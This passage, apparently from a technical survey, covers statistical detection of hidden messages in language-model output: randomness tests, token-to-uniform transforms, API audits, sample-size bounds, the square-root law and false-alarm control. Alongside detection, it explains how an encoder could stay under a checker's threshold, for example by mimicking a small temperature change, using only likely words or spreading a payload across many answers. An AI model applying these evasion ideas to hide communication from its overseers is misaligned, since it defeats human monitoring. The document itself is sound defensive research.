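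However, this test ignores the order of the delays, so TRCTC, which uses real delays, scores the same as normal traffic. The second test measures how hard it is to predict the next delay from the ones before it. It sorts delays into only five bins so that the same patterns recur often enough to count. The conditional entropy is H_m − H_(m−1), where H_m is the entropy of patterns of m consecutive delays. It measures the uncertainty about the last delay once the others are known.

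With limited data, this estimate becomes misleading for long patterns. A pattern that occurs only once has only one continuation, so the next delay seems perfectly predictable even if the delays are random. Gianvecchio and Wang therefore used the corrected conditional entropy, a measure from research on heartbeats and brain waves:

CCE_m = H_m − H_(m−1) + u_m H_1

Here u_m is the share of patterns of length m that occur only once, and H_1 is the entropy of single delays. The correction grows as the patterns get longer and repeat less often. The checker takes the lowest result across several pattern lengths.

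With five bins, the highest possible score is about 2.32 bits. Ordinary web traffic averaged 1.96 because its delays are partly predictable. For example, packets often come in bursts. TRCTC replays real delays in an order that depends on the message, which breaks up these patterns. It averaged 2.22, and the test detects it because the order is too random. MBCTC averaged only 1.16 because it updates its model every 100 packets, which makes its delays more predictable than those of ordinary traffic.

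Gianvecchio and Wang ran the tests on 100 samples of each kind of traffic, with 2,000 packets per sample. They set the cutoffs to flag about 1 percent of legitimate samples.

| Channel | Detected by the entropy test | Detected by corrected conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|
| IPCTC | 100% | 100% |
| TRCTC | 2% | 100% |
| MBCTC | 55% | 95% |
| JitterBug | 100% | 4% |

Two older methods did much worse. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, caught every IPCTC sample but no more than 3 percent of the others. The other method checked whether the variability of the delays stayed constant over time. It caught about half of the IPCTC samples and at most 4 percent of the rest, because legitimate traffic varied so much on this measure.

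The false-positive rate is uncertain because 1 percent of 100 honest samples is a single sample. The true rate could be around 5 percent. A high corrected conditional entropy was a sign of TRCTC, while a low one was a sign of MBCTC. A checker who does not know which channel to expect therefore has to run both tests and look for both high and low scores, which gives honest traffic more chances to be wrongly flagged.

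The tests also needed enough packets. IPCTC was easy to detect from 500 delays, but JitterBug was hard to detect with fewer than 1,600. The corrected conditional entropy test's detection rate for MBCTC fell from 100 percent with 2,200 delays to 27 percent with 500.

### What the successful cases had in common

In all these cases, the checker knew something about the cover distribution, and the encoder had changed that distribution. Gianvecchio and Wang based their bins on records of legitimate traffic, and the firewall's rules relied on what ordinary first packets look like.

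Westfeld's analysis of MP3Stego, a program that hides messages in music files, shows how specific this knowledge may have to be. An MP3 encoder compresses music in blocks and normally stops as soon as a block fits the available space. To hide a bit, MP3Stego keeps compressing until the block's length is odd or even, depending on the bit. This makes some blocks shorter than necessary. The encoder then lengthens later blocks to keep the overall bit rate constant, so the average length stays the same but the lengths vary more.

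Westfeld compared different versions of 25 tracks and found that this variation separated the clean files from those with as little as 28 bytes of hidden data, but chose the dividing line after seeing the results. Every MP3 encoder also has its own pattern of variation, so anyone checking a file first needs to know which program made it. Among 1,308 MP3 files of unknown origin, only 55 had a size and bit rate that could have come from MP3Stego.

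The successes also depended on the kind of cover. Gianvecchio and Wang note that their reasoning holds for complex processes such as network traffic, but not when values are independent and follow the same distribution. If delays in normal traffic were like that, TRCTC would have no patterns to break up, and no efficient test could detect it if the message was properly encrypted. The random draws inside a language model's sampler are meant to be independent in this way, so an encrypted message that replaces them will not necessarily look too random.

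## Can the tests be run on text sampled from a language model?

The tests can be run on sampled text only after a conversion, because raw model output fails randomness tests with or without a hidden message. A checker who knows the probability the model assigned to each token can convert the tokens into numbers that should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and then test those numbers.

### Asking a model for random sequences

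Raw output is most likely to pass when a user asks the model to be random. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for 500 symbols drawn at random from a set of two, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". They turned each answer into bits and ran the NIST suite on it. They tested 237 configurations of 25 models, varying the temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) and sometimes the quantisation (storing the model's weights less precisely to save memory and computing time).

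Sequences passed the tests 74 percent of the time on average when the symbols were 0 and 1, but only 46 percent with the other 30 pairs of symbols. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models do better with zeros and ones because their training data contain many binary strings. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 99 percent expected of a good generator, because an answer of about 500 bits is far too short for several of the tests.

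The failures happen mainly because the model's probabilities, not the sampler, usually determine the symbol. For most pairs, the two symbols' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the positions. Elsewhere, one symbol was clearly more likely. If the model gives "car" a probability of 0.9, a perfect sampler will choose "car" nine times out of ten.

Models show a similar bias when they pick single numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, chose 7 most often in 28 of 33 test conditions when asked to pick a random number from 1 to 10. In all 15 usable pairs of original and tuned models, the tuned model's answers were less uniform.

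The biases differ enough between configurations to serve as a fingerprint. Richardeau and colleagues trained a classifier on 57 statistics of each sequence, 31 of them from the NIST suite. Given 32 answers from one of the 237 configurations, it identified the configuration correctly 77 percent of the time. An older fingerprinting method, which they adapted for the task, reached at most 33 percent. The first version of the paper reported 96 percent from only eight answers, but a bug had leaked the correct labels into the data. With the bug fixed, the original method scored 25 percent from eight answers, and the redesigned one scored 60 percent.

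The classifier did much worse on configurations that were missing from its training data. When a tenth of the configurations were new, it flagged 41 percent of their samples as unknown, and only 23 percent of its flags were correct. For 91 percent of these samples, the closest known match differed from the new configuration in just one respect, such as the system prompt.

Models therefore fail these tests even when their output hides no message, each in its own way, so a failure shows only that the output is biased. As with photographs, a pass can be more suspicious than a failure. Richardeau and colleagues point out that the NIST tests would easily detect a provider secretly answering such requests with a proper random number generator, because the output would pass. An encrypted payload written out as zeros and ones would probably stand out in the same way.

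### Turning tokens into uniform numbers

For ordinary prose, the checker can use the randomised probability integral transform, which roughly reverses the inverse transform that some samplers use. Rammal, Zhou and Diggavi (2024), in *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility*, applied it to language models. For each token in the text, the checker takes four steps:

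1. Run the model on the prompt and the text so far, with the original settings, to get the probability of every possible next token.
2. Lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in an order that does not depend on which token the text contains.
3. Find the stretch of the line that belongs to the token in the text.
4. Pick a random point within that stretch.

The resulting number is

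z = F + u × p

where F is the total probability of the tokens that come earlier on the line, p is the probability of the token itself, and u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, "red", "blue" and "green" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the text says "blue" and u is 0.4, then z is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.62.

An honest sampler picks "red" half the time, which spreads half the points evenly over the first half of the line. The 30 percent of picks that are "blue" spread evenly over the next 30 percent, and so on. Each part of the line gets points in proportion to its length, so the numbers are uniform. This is true at each position whatever tokens came before, so the numbers are also independent. The statistician Murray Rosenblatt proved the general result for continuous quantities in 1952, and the random point in step 4 extends it to tokens.

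The number depends only on the token and its probability, not on the sampler's original draw, so the method works just as well with a Gumbel-max sampler.

Suppose an encoder has changed the sampler so that it picks the three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The checker still lays out the line using the original probabilities, so the density of the numbers in each word's stretch is the word's new probability divided by its original one.

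| Token | Stretch of the line | Honest probability | Actual probability | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "blue" | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| "green" | 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Uniform numbers would have a density of 1 everywhere. Here there are too many numbers below 0.5 and too few between 0.5 and 0.8.

The random point adds noise but does not weaken the evidence. Rammal and colleagues prove that if every token comes from the same distribution, the divergence of the numbers from uniform equals the divergence of the actual token probabilities from the honest ones. In this example, both are about 0.041 bits per token. Counting only "red", as before, gives 0.029 bits because it ignores the shortage of "blue".

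In real text the probabilities change at every position, so departures from uniformity can cancel out. Suppose the encoder alternates between probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at one position and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 at the next. The densities at the second kind of position are 0.8, 1.33 and 1, so the average over both kinds is exactly 1 everywhere. A test that pools all the numbers would not detect the encoder. But if the checker takes the numbers in pairs, the first will be below 0.5 and the second above it 36 percent of the time, rather than the expected 25 percent. Rammal and colleagues therefore test the numbers for independence as well as uniformity.

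The order of the tokens on the line also matters. If the checker always puts the most likely token first, sampling at a lower temperature than expected produces too many small numbers throughout the text. If the tokens are in vocabulary order instead, the most likely one can be anywhere on the line, and much of the excess averages out.

This may partly explain the results that Rammal and colleagues obtained with Llama 2 7B, using vocabulary order. They measured how far the numbers were from uniform, where zero is a perfect match. Text generated with the expected settings scored 0.009, text generated at a different temperature scored 0.019, and articles written after the model's release scored 0.335. The researchers counted the low score at a different temperature as a strength, because they wanted to find out whether a dataset contained anything the model could not have written itself. The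 same low score is a weakness for a checker looking for hidden messages, because an encoder might change the output no more than a small change of temperature does.

### Which tests the numbers allow

Any test designed for uniform random numbers can now be applied. Rammal and colleagues describe several from Knuth's book, including these:

| Test | What the checker does | What honest output should give |
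|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Compares the share of numbers below each point with the expected share | Only small gaps |
| Serial | Divides the range into d equal parts and counts which two parts each pair of successive numbers falls into | About equal counts for all d² combinations |
| Gap | Counts how many numbers pass before one falls in a chosen range again | Short gaps most often, with longer ones steadily rarer |
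| Permutation | Notes the order of size within each group of t numbers | All possible orders about equally common |
| Maximum-of-t | Takes the largest number in each group of t | A share of x^t below any point x |

In the three-colour example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would find a gap of 0.1, because 60 percent of the numbers are below 0.5 instead of the expected 50 percent. The serial test needs at least 5d² pairs, where d is the number of parts the checker divides the range into. That is 320 pairs for 8 parts and 20,480 for 64.

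The TestU01 batteries also accept numbers between 0 and 1, given enough of them. SP 800-22 requires bits, so the checker must write each number in binary and choose how many digits to keep. The first digit is 0 for numbers below 0.5 and 1 for the rest. In the example, it is 0 for 60 percent of tokens, the same bias as the unfair coin described earlier. The second digit is 1 about 53 percent of the time, and later digits are increasingly close to fair. Keeping 32 digits per token would make the bias harder to detect, because the few biased digits would be mixed with many that mostly reflect the checker's own random numbers. Keeping only the first digit avoids this, but a test that requires a million bits then requires a million tokens.

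Predictable tokens provide little evidence either way. If "States" has a probability of 0.99 after "United", its stretch covers almost the whole line, so the number gives almost no information about how the sampler behaved.

A sampler that hides no message could also fail because its random number generator is flawed. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (2025) reports flaws in generators from two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The PyTorch generator fails both of BigCrush's linear complexity tests, and the TensorFlow generator fails a serial test that its reference version passes. BigCrush tested very large amounts of the generators' direct output. The flaws would be much harder to detect in text, because each token reveals only the approximate value of a random draw.

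### Testing whole answers

The transform requires the checker to know every token and its probability. Two related tests require less information. Researchers developed them to check whether a company that sells access to a model is running the model it advertises, but they apply to any change in the distribution of answers, including one made by an encoder.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduced each answer to a single number that measures how unlikely its words are. The checker sends a prompt to the provider once and runs a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt 100 times. At each position in each of the 101 answers, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. They chose this score because it separated models better than four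 alternatives.

The next step is to see where the provider's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If its score is higher than 70 of them and equal to 10, the checker picks a random number between 0.70 and 0.80, which is the same device as the random point within a token's stretch. If the provider is honest, these numbers should be roughly uniform over many prompts. The checker sorts them from smallest to largest and applies the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared distances from evenly spaced values:

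ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest number. A large total means the provider's answers are not typical of the trusted copy.

Reducing an answer to its average rank discards most of the information in it. An encoder could make likely words more common in the first half of each answer and less common in the second half without changing the average. The token-by-token transform would preserve this pattern.

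Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*, needs no probabilities at all. The checker collects several answers to each prompt from the provider and from a trusted source, and compares them position by position. If both groups come from the same distribution, two answers from different groups should match at about as many positions as two answers from the same group. The test statistic is

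average matches within the first group + average matches within the second group − 2 × average matches between groups

In the table of colours, two one-word answers from the honest sampler match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. Two answers from the altered sampler match with probability 0.44, and an honest and an altered answer match with probability 0.40. The statistic therefore averages 0.38 + 0.44 − 2 × 0.40, or 0.02, compared with zero for two honest samplers. To get a p-value, the checker can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large as it was before shuffling.

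Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts that asked models to continue passages from Wikipedia. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked models, at a threshold of 0.05. The watermark result is the closest of these to detecting a hidden message, but the watermark shifts token probabilities, so it changes the distribution of the output in a way that some encoders do not. The test was also less powerful when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it must when a provider returns only text.

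Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests by giving each 100 answers from the provider. They varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model, from 0% to 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. Since the threshold was 0.05, a test that could not detect substitution would score about 0.05.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 0.64 | 0.63 |
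| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit weights | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit weights | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests easily detected jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, because these prompts change what the model writes about. Neither test reliably detected when a model used 8-bit weights, which change the probabilities only slightly. A hidden message that causes an equally small change would be just as hard to detect with 100 short answers.

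### What else makes the tests fail

These tests detect any difference between the actual and expected distributions, and differences with innocent or commercial causes are common. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta published. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a different method, based on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and flagged 7 of 28 services. Quantisation, a different model or an unusual setting could explain these findings, so none of them implies a hidden message.

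The prompt can affect whether such a change is visible. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test of a small model with 4-bit weights. The change showed up in 42 percent of queries on a prompt with many possible answers, but in only 6 percent on a prompt with a more predictable answer, barely above the expected false alarm rate.

A checker can raise the threshold to allow for honest differences, but this makes real changes harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) listed 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running a model, with different temperatures, truncation rules, system prompts and penalties for repeated words. They set the thresholds so that none of these would cause too many false alarms. With 200 requests, the rank-based test and the model equality test both had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10 percent of requests with a different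 model.

Mei and colleagues designed their own test to address this problem. The checker measures how improbable each answer is under the advertised model, compared with what is normal for that model, and finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. This accounts for most differences in settings, since they affect all the answers. The checker then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above normal. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It flagged each honest service at most 7 percent of the time.

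This solution is better at detecting substituted models than hidden messages. A substitute model writes a few very unusual answers, while an encoder may change every answer slightly, much as a different temperature would. Fitting the temperature could then hide part of the encoder's effect. An encoder that uses only likely words would also produce few surprising answers for the checker to count. Knowing the exact settings, as the company that runs the model normally does, therefore makes hidden messages much easier to detect.

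### Unknown prompts, ambiguous tokens and rounding

A missing prompt has the same effect as a wrong setting. Suppose a hidden system prompt makes the model prefer "red", which changes the true probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A checker unaware of the prompt will calculate 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and get the same uneven numbers as with the encoder. One service openly adds its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79 percent of trials with short answers and 99 percent of trials with longer ones.

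Not having the prompt can matter less as an answer gets longer, because the earlier words reveal much of what the prompt asked for. When Rammal and colleagues withheld the prompt, they could soon identify the text as the model's own using their measure. But that is easier than finding a hidden message, which requires probabilities accurate enough to show small changes in the sampler.

A checker who has only the text must also work out which tokens produced it. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Encoding a text this way always gives the same token sequence, called the canonical one. But a model generates one token at a time, and *FragToken* (2026) explains that nothing forces it to follow the merging rules. It might write "unlock" as a single token or as "un" followed by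 "lock", and the text would look the same. According to *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the number of possible token sequences for a text grows exponentially with its length.

If the model wrote "un" and "lock" but the checker assumes "unlock", the checker calculates one number instead of two, from the probability of a token the sampler never picked. Over a long text, canonical tokens will seem slightly too common.

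The error is usually small. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) assumes that a model is trained only on canonical sequences, and *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) notes that trained models put most of a text's probability on its canonical sequence. Models trained on deliberately varied tokenisations produce other sequences more often. A provider can avoid the error by recording the generated tokens.

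A missing space can cause a false alarm. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, one service running Mistral removed the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The model equality test flagged the service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19 percent. When the researchers put the space back, the model equality test flagged it in only 21 percent.

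Finally, the checker's computer may round numbers differently from the provider's, which slightly changes the probabilities and moves the boundaries between tokens on the line. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of graphics processor, the rank-based test flagged a difference in 6 to 9 percent of trials and the model equality test in 8 to 14 percent, compared with a nominal 5 percent. Rounding causes more trouble when a checker uses a known seed to recompute individual tokens. But a consistent error in the probabilities, even a tiny one, will also make the uniform numbers from honest output fail if the text is long enough.

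## How much output does detection take, and how many false alarms come with it?

The amount of output a checker needs depends on how much the encoder changes the model's choices and on how many false alarms the checker can accept. A few hundred tokens can be enough to detect a crude encoder, but detecting a bias of one percentage point in a stream of bits takes more than 30,000 bits. When very few answers carry a message, even a test with a false-positive rate of 1 percent produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

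### One threshold, two kinds of error

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more messages. Suppose an encoder makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, and a checker who suspects this counts the ones in 10,000 bits. If the cutoff flags 5 percent of sequences with no hidden message, the test catches the encoder 64 percent of the time. The detection rate falls to 37 percent when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, and to 14 percent when it is 0.1 percent.

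More data can improve both rates at once. The number of bits needed is

n = ((a √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the honest probability of a 1 and p₁ is the encoder's. The numbers a and b come from the bell curve and depend on the chosen false-positive rate and power. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 90 percent, they are 2.33 and 1.28, so the checker needs about 32,500 bits. An honest sequence of that length contains 16,250 ones on average and an encoded one contains 16,575, each with a standard deviation of about 90. The checker flags any sequence with more than 16,460 ones, which includes about 1 percent of honest sequences and 90 percent of encoded ones.

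Halving the bias quadruples the amount of data needed to detect it. Detecting a probability of 0.505 takes about 130,000 bits, and detecting one of 0.501 takes about 3.25 million.

No test detects this encoder better than counting ones. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, under which the best test between two known distributions puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. No other test with the same false-positive rate has more power. The ratio here is the probability of the output under the encoder divided by its probability under honest sampling. Each 1 in the biased bits multiplies the ratio by 1.02 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.98, so a high ratio means a large number of ones.

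The same method works for tokens from the encoder that picks "red", "blue" and "green" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each "red" multiplies the ratio by 1.2, each "blue" multiplies it by 0.67, and each "green" leaves it unchanged. Seven "red", one "blue" and two "green" tokens give a ratio of about 2.4, which is weak evidence for the encoder.

### How fast the evidence builds up

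The Chernoff–Stein lemma, also called Stein's lemma, describes how quickly errors become rarer with more data. If the checker holds the power fixed, the lowest achievable false-positive rate falls roughly as

exp(−nD)

where n is the number of tokens and D is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the honest one. D is in nats here, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) proves that no sequence of tests achieves a faster rate in the long run. *On Stein's lemma in hypotheses testing in general non-asymptotic case* (2023) treats the opposite case, in which the false-positive rate is fixed and the share of missed messages falls exponentially. The divergence then runs from the honest distribution to the encoder's.

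For the three-colour encoder, D is about 0.028 nats per token. To reduce false alarms to one in a million, the checker needs nD to equal the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8, which takes about 490 tokens.

The rule is approximate and doesn't specify the test's power. A checker that flags a text when the likelihood ratio reaches a million will catch about half of the encoder's 490-token texts. Catching 90 percent with the same cutoff requires texts of about 780 tokens.

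Both worked examples assume the same probabilities at every position. In real text, the probabilities change and each token depends on the ones before it. *The Generalized Chernoff-Stein Lemma, Applications and Examples* (2025) extends the lemma to correlated data. The divergence over the whole text then replaces nD, and the checker can calculate it by adding up each position's contribution.

### Predictable tokens add little

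Those contributions vary greatly, and a predictable token like the "States" in "United States" contributes very little. If an encoder lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.98, the divergence is only 0.004 nats, a seventh of the figure for the colours. Most encoders would leave such a token alone, so it would provide no evidence. If only one token in five offers a choice like the one between the colours, detection takes about 2,450 tokens instead of 490.

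Watermarks have an exact limit of this kind. In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) proved it for watermarks that leave each token's overall probability unchanged. For a checker with the key, the divergence at each token equals the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, however the watermark works. The choice between the three colours has an entropy of 1.49 bits. A choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.08 bits, about one eighteenth as much.

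Predictable tokens can make a test worse. When Su and colleagues ran a small model at a low temperature, tests that added up a score for every token missed slightly more watermarks as the texts grew longer. Nearly certain tokens probably added noise to the total but no signal. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because a token that is equally probable under both hypotheses leaves the ratio unchanged.

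Low entropy also limits the sender. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) notes that modern models' output is more predictable, which leaves less room for a payload. Hiding a given number of bits therefore takes more text, which gives the checker more to examine.

### Why a general battery needs more data

A checker who does not know what the encoder does has to look for many kinds of departure from randomness at once, which requires more data even when one of the tests is a good fit. The table shows how many bits different tests need to detect the probability of 0.51, again with a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 90 percent.

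| Test | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Count of ones, when the checker knows that ones will be too common | 32,500 |
| Count of ones, when the bias could go either way | 37,200 |
| The same count as one of 15 tests that share the 1 percent false-positive rate equally | 54,900 |
| Comparison of how often all 256 possible bytes occur | About 230,000 |

The last test needs seven times as much data as the first because it looks for any unevenness among the 256 values. Most of the differences it measures are due to chance, and it needs more data to distinguish the bias from all that variation. But it can also detect many patterns that a count of ones would miss.

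In a battery of randomness tests, the tests that don't match the hiding scheme detect other faults, so they mostly add chances of a false alarm. Using only a matched test avoids these extra false alarms, but the checker has to know or guess the scheme.

### The square-root law

A sender can respond by using a smaller share of the output for the payload. Each token then gives the checker less evidence, and the evidence falls faster than the payload does. This leads to the square-root law of steganography: the payload that an imperfect encoder can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of output.

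*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version of the theorem. The cover is n independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability p. The sender uses m of them on average, chosen at random, and the used bits are 1 with a different probability q. If m grows faster than √n, a checker with enough data can detect the payload with any desired accuracy, but if m grows more slowly, every detector does little better than guessing as n grows.

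For the first half of the proof, the checker counts the ones. The payload shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while the count's normal random variation grows only as √n. For the second half, Ker uses the KL divergence to limit all possible detectors. When the payload is a small share of the cover, the total divergence is about

nD ≈ m²(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)n)

This stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n.

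Suppose bits that carry hidden data are 1 with probability 0.6 and the other bits are fair. If the sender uses 3,250 of 32,500 bits, the overall probability of a 1 is 0.51, and the checker catches the sender 90 percent of the time with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. With four times as much output, the sender can use only twice as many bits at the same risk. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the same ratio. With 100 times as much output, the sender can use ten times as many. The checker will therefore eventually catch a sender who keeps hiding data at a constant rate with an imperfect encoder.

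*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) also proves the theorem for more realistic covers, in which each element depends on the one before. But the secret key that tells the receiver which positions to read must grow at least in proportion to the payload. With a shorter key there are fewer possible sets of positions, and a checker with unlimited computing power could try them all.

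Experiments on images agree with the law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports tests of three real steganography methods. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) reports similar experiments with newer hiding and detection methods on two large image sets. The law still held, although √n × log n may describe the safe payload more precisely. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that a sender can gain the extra log n factor when the message reaches the receiver without noise.

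Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* says it holds for any hiding method, while *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to schemes whose payload grows in proportion to the cover. The answer depends on whether the encoder is perfect. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, describes the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect encoders and notes that the capacity of perfect ones grows linearly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) argues that all practical schemes for digital media are imperfect because nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs or recordings. A sender with a copy of a language model knows the exact probability of each token, so the law gives a checker much less protection for text than for images.

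### Several tests on one answer

A battery of tests produces more false alarms than any one of its tests alone. With 15 independent tests at the 1 percent level, an answer with no hidden message has a 14 percent chance of failing at least one, which amounts to about 140,000 false alarms per million such answers.

The simplest way to limit false alarms from running several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests and an overall false-alarm limit of 1 percent, a test counts as a failure only if its p-value is below 0.00067. The correction works even if the tests are related, as they are when they examine the same bits. The slightly less strict Holm method compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/15, the next with 0.01/14 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

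The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false alarms. To keep this rate at or below α across m tests, the checker sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than kα/m, and flags the k smallest. The basic version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, while the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any relationship between them.

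*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares these methods on 20,000 simulated studies of a reading app. Each study measured 20 independent outcomes in two groups of 100 pupils, with a limit of 5 percent. The app had no effect in one set of studies and improved three outcomes in the other.

| Method | Studies with a false alarm when the app had no effect | Real effects found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
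| No correction | 64.4% | 2.43 |
| Bonferroni | 4.7% | 1.27 |
| Holm | 4.7% | 1.29 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4.8% | 1.54 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1.2% | 1.02 |

Bonferroni or Holm suits a checker who runs a battery of tests on one answer to find out whether anything is wrong with it. Benjamini–Hochberg is more useful for choosing which of several thousand accounts to investigate, because the checker can tolerate investigating a few innocent ones. With any of these corrections, the checker will miss real effects that uncorrected tests would find, and can recover the lost power only by collecting more data.

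### When hidden messages are rare

Even a single well-calibrated test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose ten responses in a million carry a message, and a test has a false-positive rate of 1 percent and a power of 90 percent. The test flags nine of the ten responses with a message and about 10,000 without one, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. *STEGOGUARD-LM* cites a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on the same problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, in computer intrusion detection.

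Increasing the power hardly helps, since catching the tenth carrier would add only one correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to fall to about nine in a million. At one in a million, with the same power, nine of every ten flags would be correct. Detecting the three-colour encoder at that rate and power takes about 780 tokens per response.

Before the test, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 against a given response carrying a message. Each bit of evidence for a message doubles the odds that there is one, so the checker needs 16.6 bits to reach even odds. The three-colour encoder's output provides 0.041 bits per token, so this takes about 410 tokens.

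Testing new output from the flagged accounts can remove many false alarms. If each of the 10,009 flagged responses comes from a different account, and the nine senders keep sending messages, the same test on one more response from each account would leave about 100 false alarms and eight of the senders. A third round would leave about one false alarm and seven senders. But this works only for false alarms that happen by chance. An account that fails because of a system prompt the checker doesn't know about will probably fail every time.

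A very low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. The formulas assume that the checker has the exact honest probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues found that rounding differences between computers can push the real rate above the nominal one. A checker can measure the real rate on output known to be clean, but would have to test about three million clean responses without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

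### Pooling over users and time

A short answer rarely contains enough evidence on its own. A 50-token answer from the three-colour encoder gives about two bits of evidence on average, but 20 such answers from the same account give about 41 bits, which is more than enough to overcome odds of 100,000 to 1. A checker can therefore add up the evidence by account, day or server.

Pooling works best when most of the answers carry a message. Suppose an encoder produces 1s with probability 0.51, but the sender uses it in only one answer in ten. Over all the answers, the probability of a 1 is 0.501, and detection takes 3.25 million bits. About 325,000 of those come from the encoder, ten times as many as testing the encoded answers alone would take.

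The sender can exploit this by spreading a payload thinly over many answers or accounts. Ker describes a contest between a sender, who decides how to divide the payload among the covers, and a checker, who decides how to combine the test results. Neither side has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. In 2010 only a few special cases had solutions, and Ker listed finding good ways to combine the results as an open practical problem. The square-root law still applies to the total, so an imperfect encoder cannot avoid detection indefinitely by spreading its messages.

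Pooling also adds up the checker's own errors. If rounding gives honest bits a probability of 0.501, a pool of 3.25 million of them will fail the test 90 percent of the time. Larger pools therefore require more accurate probabilities.

### Checking continuously

An operator will usually want to test output as it arrives and raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p-values are unsuitable for this because they are valid only when the amount of data is fixed in advance. Each additional test is another chance to cross the threshold by luck.

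*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* measures how much repeated testing raises the false alarm rate, using another simulation of the reading app in which the app had no effect. The testers checked the results after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped as soon as a p-value fell below 0.05. They wrongly reported an effect in 37.6 percent of the studies, compared with 5.1 percent when they ran a single test at the end.

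E-values solve this problem. An e-value is like the money a gambler has after starting with one unit and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testers can check the results as often as they like and reject the null hypothesis when the total reaches 1/α. The running total is called an e-process, and Ville's inequality gives the limit on false alarms.

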